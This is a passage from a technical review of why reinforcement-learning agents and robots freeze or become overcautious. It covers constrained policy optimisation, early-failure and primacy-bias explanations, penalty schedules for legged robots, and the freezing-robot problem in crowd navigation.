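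5. Shorten the proposed step until the estimates from the batch confirm that it meets the constraints, and then apply it.

If x is the change to the weights, the third step amounts to

maximise gᵀx subject to c + bᵀx ≤ 0 and ½xᵀHx ≤ δ.

Here g and b are the gradients of return and cost, c is the current cost minus the limit, H measures how strongly the action probabilities change with the weights, and δ is now the size of the trust region. Each update solves this small problem to get a new multiplier, so early accidents can't keep the multiplier high. But recovery steps are computed without the return, so frequent ones could push an agent towards inaction.

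Achiam and colleagues prove that the cost after an update is at most d + √(2δ)γε/(1 − γ)², where ε is the largest average cost advantage of the new policy's actions in any state. An action's cost advantage is how much more cost it is expected to lead to than the old policy's usual behaviour. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, ε is multiplied by about 1,400, so the guarantee is very loose.

In the paper's experiments, CPO did much better than this bound and held costs close to the limit. Dual ascent was less steady. In the circle task, the robot stayed roughly within the limit until it learned to run, at around iteration 350, and then its cost rose faster than the multiplier could adjust. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 kept a simpler robot within its limit but could greatly reduce its return. Newer methods, such as *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), still build on CPO.

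### The Safety Gym comparison of 2019

Two years later, Ray and colleagues compared the two approaches on harder tasks in Safety Gym. It has three robots: the wheeled Car, the four-legged Doggo and Point, which moves on a flat plane. Each has to reach goals, press buttons or push a box, with a few or many things to avoid, which makes 18 tasks with safety constraints. The layout changes at random in every episode, so an agent can't succeed by memorising a route. Later benchmarks, including *GUARD* (2023), build on Safety Gym.

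Ray and colleagues trained two standard algorithms, PPO and TRPO, with and without an adjustable multiplier, and also CPO, which is a constrained form of TRPO. They ran each of them three times per task. The averages over all 18 tasks, on a scale where PPO without a multiplier scores 1, were:

| Algorithm | Final return | Final cost above the limit | Cost rate over training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
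| PPO with multiplier | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| TRPO with multiplier | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

The adjustable multipliers kept costs close to the limit but sacrificed most of the return. CPO's return was more than twice as high, but it broke the limit on almost every task, the opposite of the 2017 finding. Ray and colleagues blame approximation errors in CPO. Zhang and colleagues list several sources of these errors, including the limited sample of episodes and the simplified formulas CPO uses to predict return and cost. Ray and colleagues also left out a learned predictor of failures that had helped CPO in the earlier experiments, so the two sets of results are not fully comparable. They tuned the settings by hand and caution that the results may not show each method at its best.

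Despite the low averages, useful work was still possible within the limit on some tasks. On the Point tasks, TRPO with a multiplier reached a return of 0.565 with almost no excess cost. On the Doggo tasks, it reached only 0.054, compared with 0.688 without the multiplier.

### When the limit itself requires inaction

A limit can cause freezing just as a heavy penalty can, if it is so strict that inaction is the best policy. Suppose the designer of the room robot allows only 0.05 collisions per episode on average. The detour causes 0.1, so the robot does best to take the detour in half of its episodes and stay put in the rest. If the designer allows no collisions, the robot should never leave its starting point.

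This isn't a failure under the theory. Tessler and colleagues prove that RCPO converges to a policy within the limit if, roughly, lowering the cost step by step always leads to such a policy. Their example is a robot that can satisfy any torque limit by applying no torque, so a motionless robot meets the guarantee as fully as one that walks within the limit.

Supporters of limits can reply that the designer at least knows what is being traded. Someone who sees the robot parked half of the time can ask whether one collision in ten episodes would be acceptable, without having to choose a penalty for collisions. A designer who can't accept inaction can also add a second limit, for example that the robot must reach the door in 80 percent of episodes. Paternain and colleagues' formulation allows this because completing a task can be one of its requirements. If no policy can meet both limits, at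 least one multiplier will keep rising, and the designer can tell from this that the requirements conflict.

This reply is weaker while the agent is still learning. Suppose the limit is 0.02 accidents per episode. An expert that fails once in fifty attempts can try the task in every episode, but a novice that fails half of the time can try it only once in 25 episodes, so it gets little practice. With a multiplier that starts at zero and rises slowly, the novice can practise more, but only by exceeding the limit during training, which means real collisions if the robot is learning in a real room.

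## The view that early failures teach too much caution

An agent has most of its accidents early in training, before it has learned to avoid them. Mani and colleagues argue that heavy punishment at this stage makes the agent overestimate danger everywhere, even where it has never failed. It then stops exploring, so it never collects the experience that would correct its estimates. They want to help the agent tell dangerous situations from safe ones without changing the penalty or limit.

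This argument draws partly on the hot stove effect, Denrell's explanation of why learners keep underestimating the options they avoid. A neural network can spread this mistake to other states, because it uses the same weights to make its estimates for every state.

Suppose an agent is exploring an island where falling into the water brings a 50-point penalty, and it has not yet found the goal. Three in ten of its moves start beside the water, and a third of those end in it, so one move in ten is penalized. If the network can't yet distinguish the shore from the interior, the estimate that best fits this experience is −5 for every move. If it can, the best estimates are about −17 at the shore and 0 inland. The accidents are the same in both cases, but only in the second does the agent learn that it can safely explore the interior.

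### Primacy bias

Mani and colleagues link this overestimation to primacy bias. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022) defines this as a tendency to overfit early experience in a way that damages later learning. Many algorithms store past experience in a replay buffer and train on it repeatedly, so the network has usually trained most on the oldest data.

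One experiment took this to an extreme with a simulated four-legged robot learning to run. After the robot had collected only 100 data points, its networks were updated 100,000 times on that data before normal training resumed. The robot had still not recovered after almost a million further steps.

In a second experiment, Nikishin and colleagues tested whether the problem was the data or the network. They trained an agent with nine updates per step, and it performed badly. When they gave its stored experience to an agent with fresh networks, the second agent quickly approached the best possible performance, so the first had collected good enough data but failed to learn from it. Their remedy is to periodically reset some or all of the network's layers while keeping the replay buffer. On a set of simulated control tasks, this raised the average score of SAC, a standard algorithm, from 501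 to 656, excluding the top and bottom quarters of the results.

Later work disputes the overfitting explanation. In *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios* (2024), Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues repeated the first experiment on another task with 1,000 data points and up to 100,000 updates. The agents' value estimates became far too high, even for situations in their data, which overfitting would not produce. The agents could recover, but slowly. When the researchers limited the size of the signals inside the value network, the agent started learning immediately. The survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a wider shift from explanations based on early overfitting to measurable causes such as inactive neurons and growing weights.

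Primacy bias is weak evidence for the view that early failures cause excessive caution. It shows that early training can do lasting damage, but the agents in Hussing and colleagues' experiment were far too optimistic, and the failing agent in Nikishin and colleagues' second experiment had useful data that it couldn't learn from. By contrast, Mani and colleagues describe a pessimistic agent that stops collecting useful data.

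### Shuttling on an island

Their main example of such an agent comes from Island Navigation, a small grid world that Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) introduced in *AI Safety Gridworlds*. The agent has to cross an island to a goal, and the episode ends if it enters the water. In the original version, reaching the goal earned 50 points, each step subtracted 1, and there was only one map. Leike and colleagues trained two standard algorithms on it, and both learned to reach the goal after entering the water more than 100 times. The test also provided the agent's distance to the nearest water, but the algorithms did not use it.

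Mani and colleagues made four maps with different starting points, goals and water cells, and picked one at random for each episode so that the agent could not succeed by memorising the moves for a single map. Entering the water ended the episode with a heavy penalty, and only reaching the goal earned a reward. The agent saw an image of the whole grid and could move left, right, up or down, but had no action for staying put. It learned with DQN, an algorithm that chooses actions by their estimated value.

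This was the agent mentioned earlier that ended up shuttling between a few cells near its starting point until the 100-step cutoff. It avoided the water but failed to reach the goal consistently. Its value estimates were low across the whole island, even in cells far from the water.

Mani and colleagues then trained a second agent that also received the number of steps to the nearest water cell. This agent gave low values to cells beside the water and high values to cells three steps away. It explored more of the island and eventually learned the optimal policy.

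The shuttling agent missed a better policy, since inaction was not the best choice even with this penalty. Moves on this grid have predictable effects, so an agent that knows a dry route can follow it without risk. In the earlier formula, the probability of failure p is then 0, and the attempt is worth the full reward R however large the penalty P is.

Low estimates everywhere don't fully explain the shuttling, however, because lowering all of DQN's estimates equally wouldn't change which action it chooses. The agent probably preferred the cells near the start because it had crossed them many times without an accident, which would raise their estimates slightly above the rest. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a similar failure in a maze, where a cautious agent took neither path to the goal, apparently because it overestimated the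 cost of the safer one.

The experiment also doesn't show that the timing of the failures mattered. Both agents could fail early, and they differed only in that one received the distance to the water. The result is good evidence that an agent can become too cautious when it can't tell which cells are dangerous. A test of the effect of early failures would have to vary when the failures or penalties occurred.

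### The hand that stopped moving

The evidence closest to literal freezing comes from AdroitHandPen, a task in which a simulated hand with 24 movable joints must turn a pen to a given orientation. Dropping the pen incurs a cost of 1 and can't be undone, so an episode's cost is at most 1. A cost limit of 0.1 allows the hand to drop the pen in about one episode in ten, and a limit of 0.01 in about one in a hundred.

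Mani and colleagues trained the hand with CPO, the algorithm that tries to keep every update within the cost limit, and repeated the training with different limits. With lower limits, the hand dropped fewer pens but learned less about the task. With a limit of 0.01, it learned not to move at all. They attribute this to the penalties the agent received early in training, and say that lowering CPO's limit is essentially the same as penalising failures more heavily.

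This is roughly true of the policy CPO searches for. In the room example, a limit of 0.25 collisions per episode corresponds to a penalty of 5 points per collision, and a limit of 0.05 corresponds to a penalty of 21. A stricter limit never corresponds to a smaller penalty.

It is less accurate for the start of training, which matters most to their argument. If no small change would bring the cost within the limit, CPO makes a recovery step, which Achiam and colleagues define as

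new weights = old weights − √(2δ / bᵀH⁻¹b) × H⁻¹b.

As before, b is the gradient of the cost, and H and δ keep the action probabilities close to the current ones. Neither the reward nor the cost limit appears in this formula. So if an untrained hand drops the pen far more often than a limit of 0.1 allows, CPO makes the same updates from the same data whether the limit is 0.1 or 0.01.

The two runs diverge once drops are rare enough for CPO to be able to meet the looser limit of 0.1. Under that limit, CPO can then start using the reward to choose its updates, while under the limit of 0.01 it may continue to make recovery steps that only reduce the cost. The hand may therefore have stopped moving under the stricter limit because it was trained for longer only to avoid drops, even if its first failures had the same effect under both limits.

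A limit of 0.01 may also be too strict for the task. If the best policy for turning the pen drops it in 5% of episodes, the hand could use that policy in only one episode in five and would have to keep still in the rest. That would still be better than never moving, so a hand that never moves has probably not found the best policy within the limit. Mani and colleagues likewise call the motionless policy a local optimum.

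### Predicting the distance to danger

The researchers gave the island agent its distance to the water, but a robot in a new environment usually has to work out for itself where the danger is. Mani and colleagues therefore train a second network, the steps-to-cost model, to predict how soon the agent will reach an unsafe state.

The training data comes from the agent's own episodes. After each episode, the program labels every state with the number of steps until the next failure. If the hand drops the pen on step 50, the state at step 49 gets the label 1 and the one at step 20 gets the label 30. The largest possible label is the safety horizon, which is 80 steps in the Safety Gym tasks and 40 in the others. A state with no failure ahead also gets this label.

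The program then groups the labels into bins of four steps. With a horizon of 40 there are ten bins, and a label of 30 falls into the eighth. For each state s, the model outputs a probability for every bin. Its loss is

L(s) = −log S_k(s),

where S_k(s) is the probability it gives to the correct bin k. If that probability is 0.1, the loss is about 2.3, and if it is 0.5, the loss is about 0.7. Training lowers the average loss over the agent's recent experience, including episodes from slightly older policies.

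Finally, the program adds the model's output to the agent's input. The hand's policy still receives the joint angles and the pen's position, and now also gets ten probabilities describing how near a failure is. The reward, cost limit and learning algorithm stay the same, so the agent doesn't earn extra reward for exploring. The model doesn't block any actions.

This could reduce excessive caution because a failed episode also shows which states were safer than others. The drop came at step 50, so the hand was close to failure at step 49 but still had 30 steps left at step 20. If the policy learns to use this difference, it can be careful near a drop without avoiding movement altogether.

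### Results with and without the model

Mani and colleagues tested the model on the hand task, on simulated driving in traffic, and on two Safety Gym tasks in which a robot drives to a goal (PointGoal1) or presses buttons in order (PointButton1). With CPO, the averages over five runs were:

| Task and measure | CPO | CPO with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Hand: return | 4,154 | 7,176 |
| Hand: failures during training | 6,667 | 4,797 |
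| Driving: success rate | 0.088 | 0.47 |
| Driving: total cost during training | 2,715 | 1,997 |
| PointGoal1: return | 6.25 | 11.63 |
| PointGoal1: cost per 100 steps | 1.61 | 1.49 |
| PointButton1: return | 0.91 | 2.21 |
| PointButton1: cost per 100 steps | 1.64 | 1.53 |

The agents achieved more and had fewer accidents on all four tasks. The success rate in driving was 0.47, but it varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.34. Three other algorithms also improved with the model on every task.

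However, the hand results don't show that the model can unfreeze an agent. Mani and colleagues used a limit of 0.1 in these runs because the hand learned nothing about the task at a limit of 0, and at 0.1 it earned a fair return even without the model. When they varied the priority given to safety, the model improved the balance between return and failures, but stricter settings lowered the return with or without the model.

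They also compared ways of training the model. It helped more when it learned from earlier policies' data as well as the current policy's episodes. This fits poorly with the link to primacy bias, because the usual remedy for primacy bias is to make the network forget what it learned earlier, and here using older data helped.

In another experiment, they trained the model on the button task and then gave it to a new agent learning the goal task. That agent learned faster than one using plain CPO, which suggests that a rough idea of where the danger lies helps from the start. But with the model fixed, it ended up performing worse than an agent whose model had learned on the goal task itself.

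*Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations* (Keswani and Bhattacharyya, 2025) tested the model independently, with mixed results. It added the model to five algorithms and trained them on recorded traffic scenes from two datasets, Waymo and NuPlan. On Waymo, the model made CPO more cautious: its success rate fell from 0.88 to 0.82 and its cost from 2.00 to 1.52. The success rates of the other four algorithms rose. On NuPlan, two algorithms succeeded more often with the model and three less often, although CPO's rate hardly changed. Keswani and Bhattacharyya suggest that CPO's restrictions on each update may combine badly with the predictions in complex traffic. Another possible reason is that CPO without the model already reached its destination in 88% of the Waymo scenes, so there was little excess caution to remove.

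Mani and colleagues acknowledge two limits of their model. It looks only a fixed number of steps ahead, so it would rate the start of a long one-way track as safe even if the track led to certain disaster. It also treats all failures as equally bad, whereas real accidents vary in severity.

### Resetting the network

If early training has damaged the network, resetting it should help. Mani and colleagues tried this with DQN, and the agent had significantly more failures during training without performing significantly better. In Nikishin and colleagues' experiments, fresh networks learned well from the old agent's data. A likely reason for the difference is that a cautious agent's data covers too little of the environment for any network to learn the task. This explanation supports Mani and colleagues' claim that the agent stops exploring, but also suggests that the problem differs from the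 one Nikishin and colleagues identified.

Resets also undermine safety because they put an inexperienced agent back in charge. In *Sample-Efficient and Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning via Reset Deep Ensemble Agents* (2023), Kim, Shin and colleagues reset a cautious algorithm on three Safety Gym tasks. Its return rose slightly, but its safety cost during training rose sharply because it had forgotten which states to avoid. They had more success with two agents that they reset in turn. A selection rule favoured actions with high estimated value and low estimated safety cost, so the more experienced agent made most of the decisions while the other relearned. This gave better returns than ordinary resets, with a much lower safety cost during training.

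### Early failures or a limit that is too strict

The CPO experiment can't separate the effect of early failures from the effect of a strict limit, because each run kept the same limit throughout. The same problem arises with the piano-playing robot hands in *OmniPiano* (2026), where CPO played less accurately with strict limits on motor power than with loose ones, and still exceeded the strictest limit after 5 million steps. The strict limits may have hindered early learning, or accurate playing may need more power than they allow.

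A better test keeps the final limit the same and changes only how strict the limit is early in training. In *Efficient Exploration Using Extra Safety Budget in Constrained Policy Optimization*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023) loosened the constraint early in training and tightened it later. Their agents performed much better than the baselines under the same final limit. *Imitate the Good and Avoid the Bad* (2023) also reports better final performance when training begins with a looser limit. These results suggest that a strict early limit can hurt performance even when the final limit is achievable, although an agent with a looser limit also gets more practice.

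*Safety Modulation* (2025) uses a similar schedule so that the agent doesn't settle in a safe region before it has explored enough. The limit starts at η times its final value d, where η > 1, and falls in equal steps. With η = 3 and d = 0.1, for example, the hand could at first drop the pen in three episodes out of ten. The paper's second reason for a loose initial limit is that the network's early cost predictions are unreliable and may lead to excessive penalties.

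There is also evidence that a strict start doesn't always trap the agent, at least if the limit is relaxed later. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) proposes starting with a very strict limit and gradually relaxing it, on the theory that an agent can quickly learn which actions are extremely unsafe. It reports that even a simple such schedule can improve both safety and performance.

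A more direct test for the hand would be to continue training a policy that can already turn the pen, with the limit of 0.01. If it kept turning the pen within the limit, the limit would be achievable, and the original agent must have become stuck while learning. If this policy also stopped moving, the limit would be the more likely cause.

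## The view that penalties arrive before the skill

Loosening a cost limit early in training resembles an older practice in legged robotics, where engineers start with small penalties and raise them later. They argue that the final penalties may suit a robot that can walk, but that a robot that can't walk yet loses the same points for moving and earns almost nothing in return, so it learns to keep still.

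Most of these penalties are for strain and clumsiness rather than accidents. The robot loses points for high motor torque, fast joint movement, jerky motion and slipping feet. Designers use these penalties because a policy trained in simulation without them may move in ways that don't work on a real robot.

### Clumsy steps and skilled steps

Suppose a robot is learning to walk forward, and standing still scores zero. Clumsy steps earn 2 points per second for slight progress but incur 5 in penalties. A practised gait earns 10 points per second and, for simplicity, incurs the same penalties. Walking well therefore scores 5 points per second more than standing still, so the penalties are not too high for the finished policy. But the beginner loses 3 points per second, and the easiest way for it to improve its score is to move less.

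If the designer multiplies all the penalties by a factor k, clumsy steps are worth 2 − 5k. They beat standing still when k is below 0.4, so starting with a small k gives the robot a reason to practise.

### The ANYmal schedule

Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues used such a factor for the ANYmal robot in *Learning agile and dynamic motor skills for legged robots*. The robot moved unnaturally when penalties on joint torque and speed were low, and stood still when they were high. They argue that standing is a good local optimum when motion carries a high penalty. The control system probably made this optimum easy to reach. The network outputs target joint positions, so even an untrained policy tends to keep the robot standing, and training starts close to the do-nothing policy.

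After each training update, their penalty schedule changes k by the rule

k ← k^0.997, starting from k = 0.3.

Because k is between 0 and 1, raising it to a power slightly below 1 at each update moves it a little closer to 1. After j updates, k is 0.3^(0.997^j), which is about 0.41 after 100 updates, 0.76 after 500 and 0.94 after 1,000. In the walking tasks, k multiplies the costs for torque, joint speed, low foot clearance, foot slip, body tilt and abrupt changes in torque, but not the cost for missing the commanded speed or turning rate. Following the commands therefore counts more than three times as much, relative to the penalties, at the start of training as at the end.

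In the example above, k passes 0.4 after about 91 updates. By then the robot must earn more than 2 points per second, or standing still becomes the better choice again. After 500 updates it must earn more than 3.8, and in the end more than 5. The schedule works only if the robot's skill grows faster than the penalties.

Hwangbo and colleagues recommend starting k low enough to keep the robot from standing still at first, which a designer can check by watching the first hundred updates. They set the exponent so that k reaches about 0.9 or more by the end of training. The same starting value and exponent worked for following commands, running fast and getting up after a fall, and the researchers suspect that many other rules with a similar shape would work as well.

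The trained robot ran at 1.5 metres per second, 25 percent faster than ANYmal's previous record. It was still walking when the penalties were close to full strength, which suggests that standing still had been only a local optimum. But the paper's ablations, experiments that remove one part of a method, concern the model of the motors, so they don't show how often ANYmal would have stood still without the penalty schedule.

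### Falling over to stop the losses

Penalties that come too early can also teach a robot to fall. *RMA* (2021) reports this for a legged robot trained with all the penalties from the start. A fall ends the episode, which stops further losses. If a robot would lose 2 points on each of the next 200 steps, falling now with a 50-point penalty leaves it 350 points better off. *RMA* prevents this by multiplying the penalties by a small number at first, following the ANYmal strategy.

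Hwangbo and colleagues found that the task cost can cause the same problem. Early in training, the policy follows commands badly, so if the cost keeps growing with the error, falling can have a lower total cost than staying upright. They therefore passed the error through a bell-shaped function that keeps the cost within fixed bounds.

### Solo12 with and without a schedule

Solo12 is a light four-legged robot. Aractingi, Léziart and colleagues (2023), in *Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, observed that it could learn to ignore the commanded speed and stand still, because standing keeps several penalties low at once. Their reward is

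r = r_vel − k × r_pen,

where r_vel is the reward for matching the commanded speed and r_pen is the sum of the penalties. The factor k rises in a straight line from 0 to 1, so at first the robot can move in any manner that follows the command. Sensor noise and the commanded speeds increase more slowly, and rough ground appears only in the last 1,000 of about 10,000 training updates.

They also trained robots without the schedule, which makes this one of the few direct tests of the idea. Over three runs, these robots learned more slowly, varied more from run to run and ended with a lower average reward. Their penalties stayed low, but they followed the speed commands poorly. A small k may account for some of the scheduled robots' early lead, because smaller penalties directly raise the reward, but it can't explain the gap at the end, when both groups faced the full penalties.

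Another comparison kept the penalty schedule but introduced rough ground from the start. Those robots also kept penalties low and followed commands poorly, so weak early penalties may not help much if the task is too hard at the start of training. Robots trained on speed alone followed their commands very well but ignored all the penalties. Aractingi and colleagues report average rewards, not distances walked, so the results show that the schedule helped but not how many of the other robots stood still.

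Demands other than penalties can also come too early. *Kinematics-Aware Multi-Policy Reinforcement Learning for Force-Capable Humanoid Loco-Manipulation* (2025) trained a humanoid's lower body to walk and track force targets. Training converged by update 8,000 when the force targets increased only after the robot met a performance condition. Without that condition, training never converged, which the paper attributes to the robot having to track forces before it had learned basic walking.

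### Schedules tied to progress

The ANYmal and Solo12 schedules depend on time, so they raise the penalties whether or not the robot has learned anything. Some recent projects tie the increase to the robot's performance instead. *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025) did this for about 1,000 simulated robots with two, four or six legs. A coefficient starts at 0 and multiplies every penalty. It rises by 0.01 after an episode in which the robot doesn't fall and its average speed error is below 0.4 metres per second, and drops by 0.01 after any other episode.

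If the robot passes this test with probability p, the coefficient changes by 0.01 × (2p − 1) per episode on average, so it tends to rise only while the robot passes more than half the time. If stronger penalties made the robot stop and miss its commanded speed, the coefficient would fall again.

The final penalties in that project would overwhelm an untrained policy. A four-legged robot with 12 joints loses 10 points per step if one joint gets too close to its limit, while perfect tracking earns at most 3. According to the paper, raising the penalties gradually made training less sensitive to their exact sizes. The same coefficients worked for all the robots, although the researchers adjusted four coefficients to improve the humanoids' gait.

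*Shape Your Body* (Bohlinger and Peters, 2026) uses a similar coefficient to train one policy on up to 50 robots. The coefficient also controls how far each robot's body may differ from its standard design, so the policy trains on the standard design first. The paper's method replaces any negative sum of rewards and penalties with zero, which removes the incentive to end an episode by falling.

The test of progress matters because a motionless robot may pass it. In the project with 1,000 robots, a robot told to walk at 0.3 metres per second could stand still and keep its error below 0.4. *GeCCo* (Atanassov, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses a test that is harder to pass by standing still. Its ANYmal robot has to put its feet on a series of target points. The penalties for misplacing a foot or moving it off a correct point start at zero and rise with the difficulty level. The level goes up when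 the robot completes at least 10 stages in an episode, which a robot that stayed in one place would rarely do, and goes down when it completes fewer than 5.

Bora (2026), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, describes a progress test that failed to detect a robot's errors. A simulated humanoid had to lift one leg, and the program made the movement larger whenever the average joint error was below 0.25 radians. The robot passed the test all seven times, although the lifting hip missed its target by 59 degrees. The average hid this error because one joint in ten that is off by about 1 radian for 30 percent of the movement adds only 0.03 radians to the average. Requiring the robot not to fall didn't help either, because it could stay upright by keeping both feet on the ground.

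This test controlled the size of a movement, but a penalty schedule that relied on it would have made the same mistake. Bora recommends measuring the largest error, checking that the foot leaves the ground, and recording how often the test blocks an increase. The training program should also save the current difficulty level. In one case, a restart lowered the top speed in training from 1.7 to 1.0 metres per second, and the program didn't raise it again for 2,000 updates.

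### Constraints as Terminations

Another way to be lenient with beginners is to make a violation reduce later rewards instead of subtracting points. Simulations often end an episode when the robot's body hits the ground, so the robot loses everything it could still have earned. Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, turned this into a graded method called Constraints as Terminations. Each violation brings a probability δ of losing all reward from that step on. In practice, the program multiplies those rewards by 1 − δ, and the robot keeps moving in the simulation. With positive rewards, the agent maximizes the expected value of

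(1 − δ₀)r₀ + γ(1 − δ₀)(1 − δ₁)r₁ + γ²(1 − δ₀)(1 − δ₁)(1 − δ₂)r₂ + …

At each step, δ is the largest value over all constraints i of

pᵢ × min(vᵢ/mᵢ, 1).

Here vᵢ is the size of the violation, or 0 if there is none. mᵢ is a running average of the worst violations in recent batches, and pᵢ is the highest probability allowed for that constraint. Suppose the torque limit is 3 newton-metres, the robot applies 4, and the worst recent violations average 2. With pᵢ = 0.05, δ is 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025, so the robot keeps 97.5 percent of its later rewards. As the robot learns to stay closer to the limit, mᵢ shrinks, and small violations produce a larger δ.

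pᵢ is always 1 for collisions of the knees or body and for excessive foot forces. For the other constraints, it rises from 0.05 to 0.25 during training, so the method has its own penalty schedule.

The formula also shows why ending the episode at every violation impairs exploration. With γ = 0.99, a robot that earns 1 point per step and never breaks a constraint collects about 100 points in the long run. It collects about 16 if δ is 0.05 at every step, about 3 if δ is 0.25, and nothing if δ is 1, however well it moves. A beginner facing more than 60 constraints almost always breaks at least one, so all its actions seem equally worthless and the algorithm can't identify which changes would help. With a graded δ, a smaller violation leaves more reward, so the robot can learn to reduce its violations.

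Chane-Sane and colleagues tested this with a simulated Solo12 on flat ground, training each method four times. In the table below, N-P3O is their version of an existing algorithm that penalizes constraint violations.

| Method | Total reward | Time over the torque limit |
|---|---|---|
| Every violation ends the episode | 0 | – |
| pᵢ = 1 for all constraints | 0 | – |
| N-P3O | 593.2 | 8% |
| CaT | 682.9 | 0.5% |

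The zeros show that strict enforcement from the start can prevent learning altogether. The comparison has no run with pᵢ fixed at 0.25, so it doesn't test whether the rise from 0.05 to 0.25 was necessary. The successful runs may have needed only mild enforcement, with or without a schedule.

On the real robot, policies trained with CaT climbed stairs head-on in every attempt and a slope in 97.5 percent of attempts. They crossed the stairs sideways in only 42.5 percent, and the failures were often because the robot did not walk. Another version counted not matching the commanded speed as a violation, so standing still also reduced later rewards. It crossed the stairs sideways in 85 percent of attempts, but the share of time over the torque limit there rose from 0.3 to 1.8 percent.

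### Unsafe practice, tuning and late penalties

One objection is that weak early penalties allow dangerous behaviour. *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025) trained a four-legged robot on the task reward alone, and it tilted by more than 30 degrees and broke the constraints with an estimated probability of 0.85. Both figures were significantly lower with a fixed penalty. The danger is less of a problem for schedules used in simulation, where ANYmal and Solo12 did their clumsy practice before walking on real ground, but it remains for a robot that has to learn on its own hardware. The paper's alternative, ROGER, continuously adjusts the weights, shifting weight from the task to the penalty when the robot tilts and back when it is steady, so an untrained robot need not face strong penalties all the time.

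Schedules also give the designer more to tune. A time-based schedule needs a starting value and a speed, and a progress-based one needs a test that a motionless robot can't pass. The experience with 1,000 robots suggests that one rule can work for many robot bodies, so the extra tuning is a less serious objection for walking than for tasks where progress is harder to measure.

Other researchers have made robots move by changing the task reward. In *Artificial Intelligence for Prosthetics* (2019), one team's simulated walker stood still because the penalty for not moving was very low. The team multiplied that penalty by eight, with a cap, so that standing earned slightly less than zero. The robot in *Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026) never crossed an obstacle when it was rewarded only for tracking its commanded velocity. The researchers fixed this by adding a bonus for keeping its forward speed close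 to the command.

The most serious objection is that the robot may go back to standing still once the penalties reach full strength. Suppose the practised gait earns 10 points per second but loses 12 at full penalties. Under the ANYmal schedule, the penalties would exceed the reward for walking after about 630 updates, and further training would favour standing. A progress-based rule could lower the penalties again, but then the robot would never learn to walk under the penalties the designer wanted.

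The Solo12 robot shows a milder form of this problem. Aractingi and colleagues varied the weight of the penalty on power loss but kept the same schedule. At a commanded speed of 1.5 metres per second, raising the weight from 0 to 10 cut power use from 17.7 to 7.7 watts but increased the speed error from 0.079 to 0.198 metres per second. They say that training fails at higher weights. Even at 20, the error was only 0.275 metres per second, so at these weights the strong late penalties made the robot follow commands less accurately but did not stop it walking.

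## The view that robots freeze because they misjudge people

A robot can also freeze without having learned from a penalty. Many robots that move among people use a planner, a program that predicts where everyone will walk and then searches for a safe path. If the predictions leave out how people make room for each other, the planner may find no safe path through a crowd that a person could cross easily. Those who attribute freezing to such predictions want to correct the robot's model of people, and they expect little from changes to penalties or limits.

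### The freezing robot problem

Trautman and Krause (2010) described the "freezing robot problem" in *Unfreezing the robot*. Once a crowd is complex enough, the planner rates every forward path as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless detours. They consider this a mistake because a usable path usually exists.

Uncertainty seems the obvious cause. The further ahead a planner looks, the less sure it is where each person will be, until the places where someone might be cover the whole floor. Other researchers had therefore worked on sharper predictions. Trautman and Krause argued that this misses the cause, and Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, sets out the mathematics. The planner picks the robot path f_R with the lowest expected cost,

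J(f_R) = ∫ c(f_R, f₁, …, f_n) p(f₁, …, f_n | z) df.

Here f₁ to f_n are the paths of the n people, z is what the robot has observed, and p is the probability of each combination of paths. The cost c is the length of the robot's path plus penalties for collisions.

Suppose the predictions are perfect, so all the probability falls on the paths people will actually take. The robot still has to fit its own path into the floor they leave free. Each extra person leaves less free floor, so the lowest possible cost rises with n. Uncertainty can only raise it further.

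Even a sparse crowd can be a problem for the robot if people walk towards it shoulder to shoulder. They would step apart to let it through, but a planner that treats their paths as fixed sends the robot around the whole group. In one cafeteria run, the robot made such a wide detour that it hit a wall.

The error is that p does not depend on f_R, so nothing the robot does can change where people go. Trautman rejected the opposite assumption, that everyone gives way to the robot, because it would make the robot aggressive and possibly dangerous. His model treats the robot as one more member of the crowd. It starts with a separate prediction for each path, and then multiplies the probability of each combination by

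1 − α exp(−d²/2h²)

for every pair and every moment, where d is the distance between the two, h sets the safety margin and α the strength of the effect. With α = 0.99, the factor is 0.01 if both would be in the same spot, 0.40 at distance h and 0.99 at 3h. Combinations that contain a collision become very unlikely, while those in which both sides swerve a little remain. The robot then follows its own part of the most probable combination. If someone keeps walking straight at it, that evidence outweighs the assumption of cooperation and the robot goes around them.

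Trautman tested several planners over 488 runs in a busy cafeteria at Caltech. At densities near 1 person per square metre, the fullest version of his model did about as well as a human operator steering the robot remotely. A planner that did not model cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the full model. This is good evidence for modelling cooperation, although the comparison measures unsafe behaviour rather than how often the robot stood still.

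A robot that assumes people will cooperate can still freeze. ORCA, a widely used planner, assumes that each side will do half of the avoiding. *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal, 2026) tested it in a simulated arena of 3 by 3 metres and gave it everyone's exact position and velocity. As the crowd grew from 11 to 21 people, the share of runs in which the robot reached its goal without a collision fell from 95.2% to 74.8%, and it froze more often. In crowds this dense, often no velocity satisfies all of ORCA's constraints.

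### How a learned navigator could come to wait

A planner of this kind needs no training, so it can freeze the first time it meets a dense crowd. A robot trained by reinforcement learning usually doesn't explicitly search for a safe path. It freezes if it has learned to wait rather than move, and a collision penalty is one possible reason.

*L2B* (Nishimura and Yonetani, 2020) uses a typical reward. The robot gets 1 point for reaching its goal, less an amount that grows with the time taken. It loses 0.25 for a collision and a little for coming uncomfortably close to someone. Otherwise its reward is zero, even when time runs out. *A New Trajectory-Oriented Approach to Enhancing Comprehensive Crowd Navigation Performance* (2025) lists the same collision penalty and a mild penalty for closeness as common practice.

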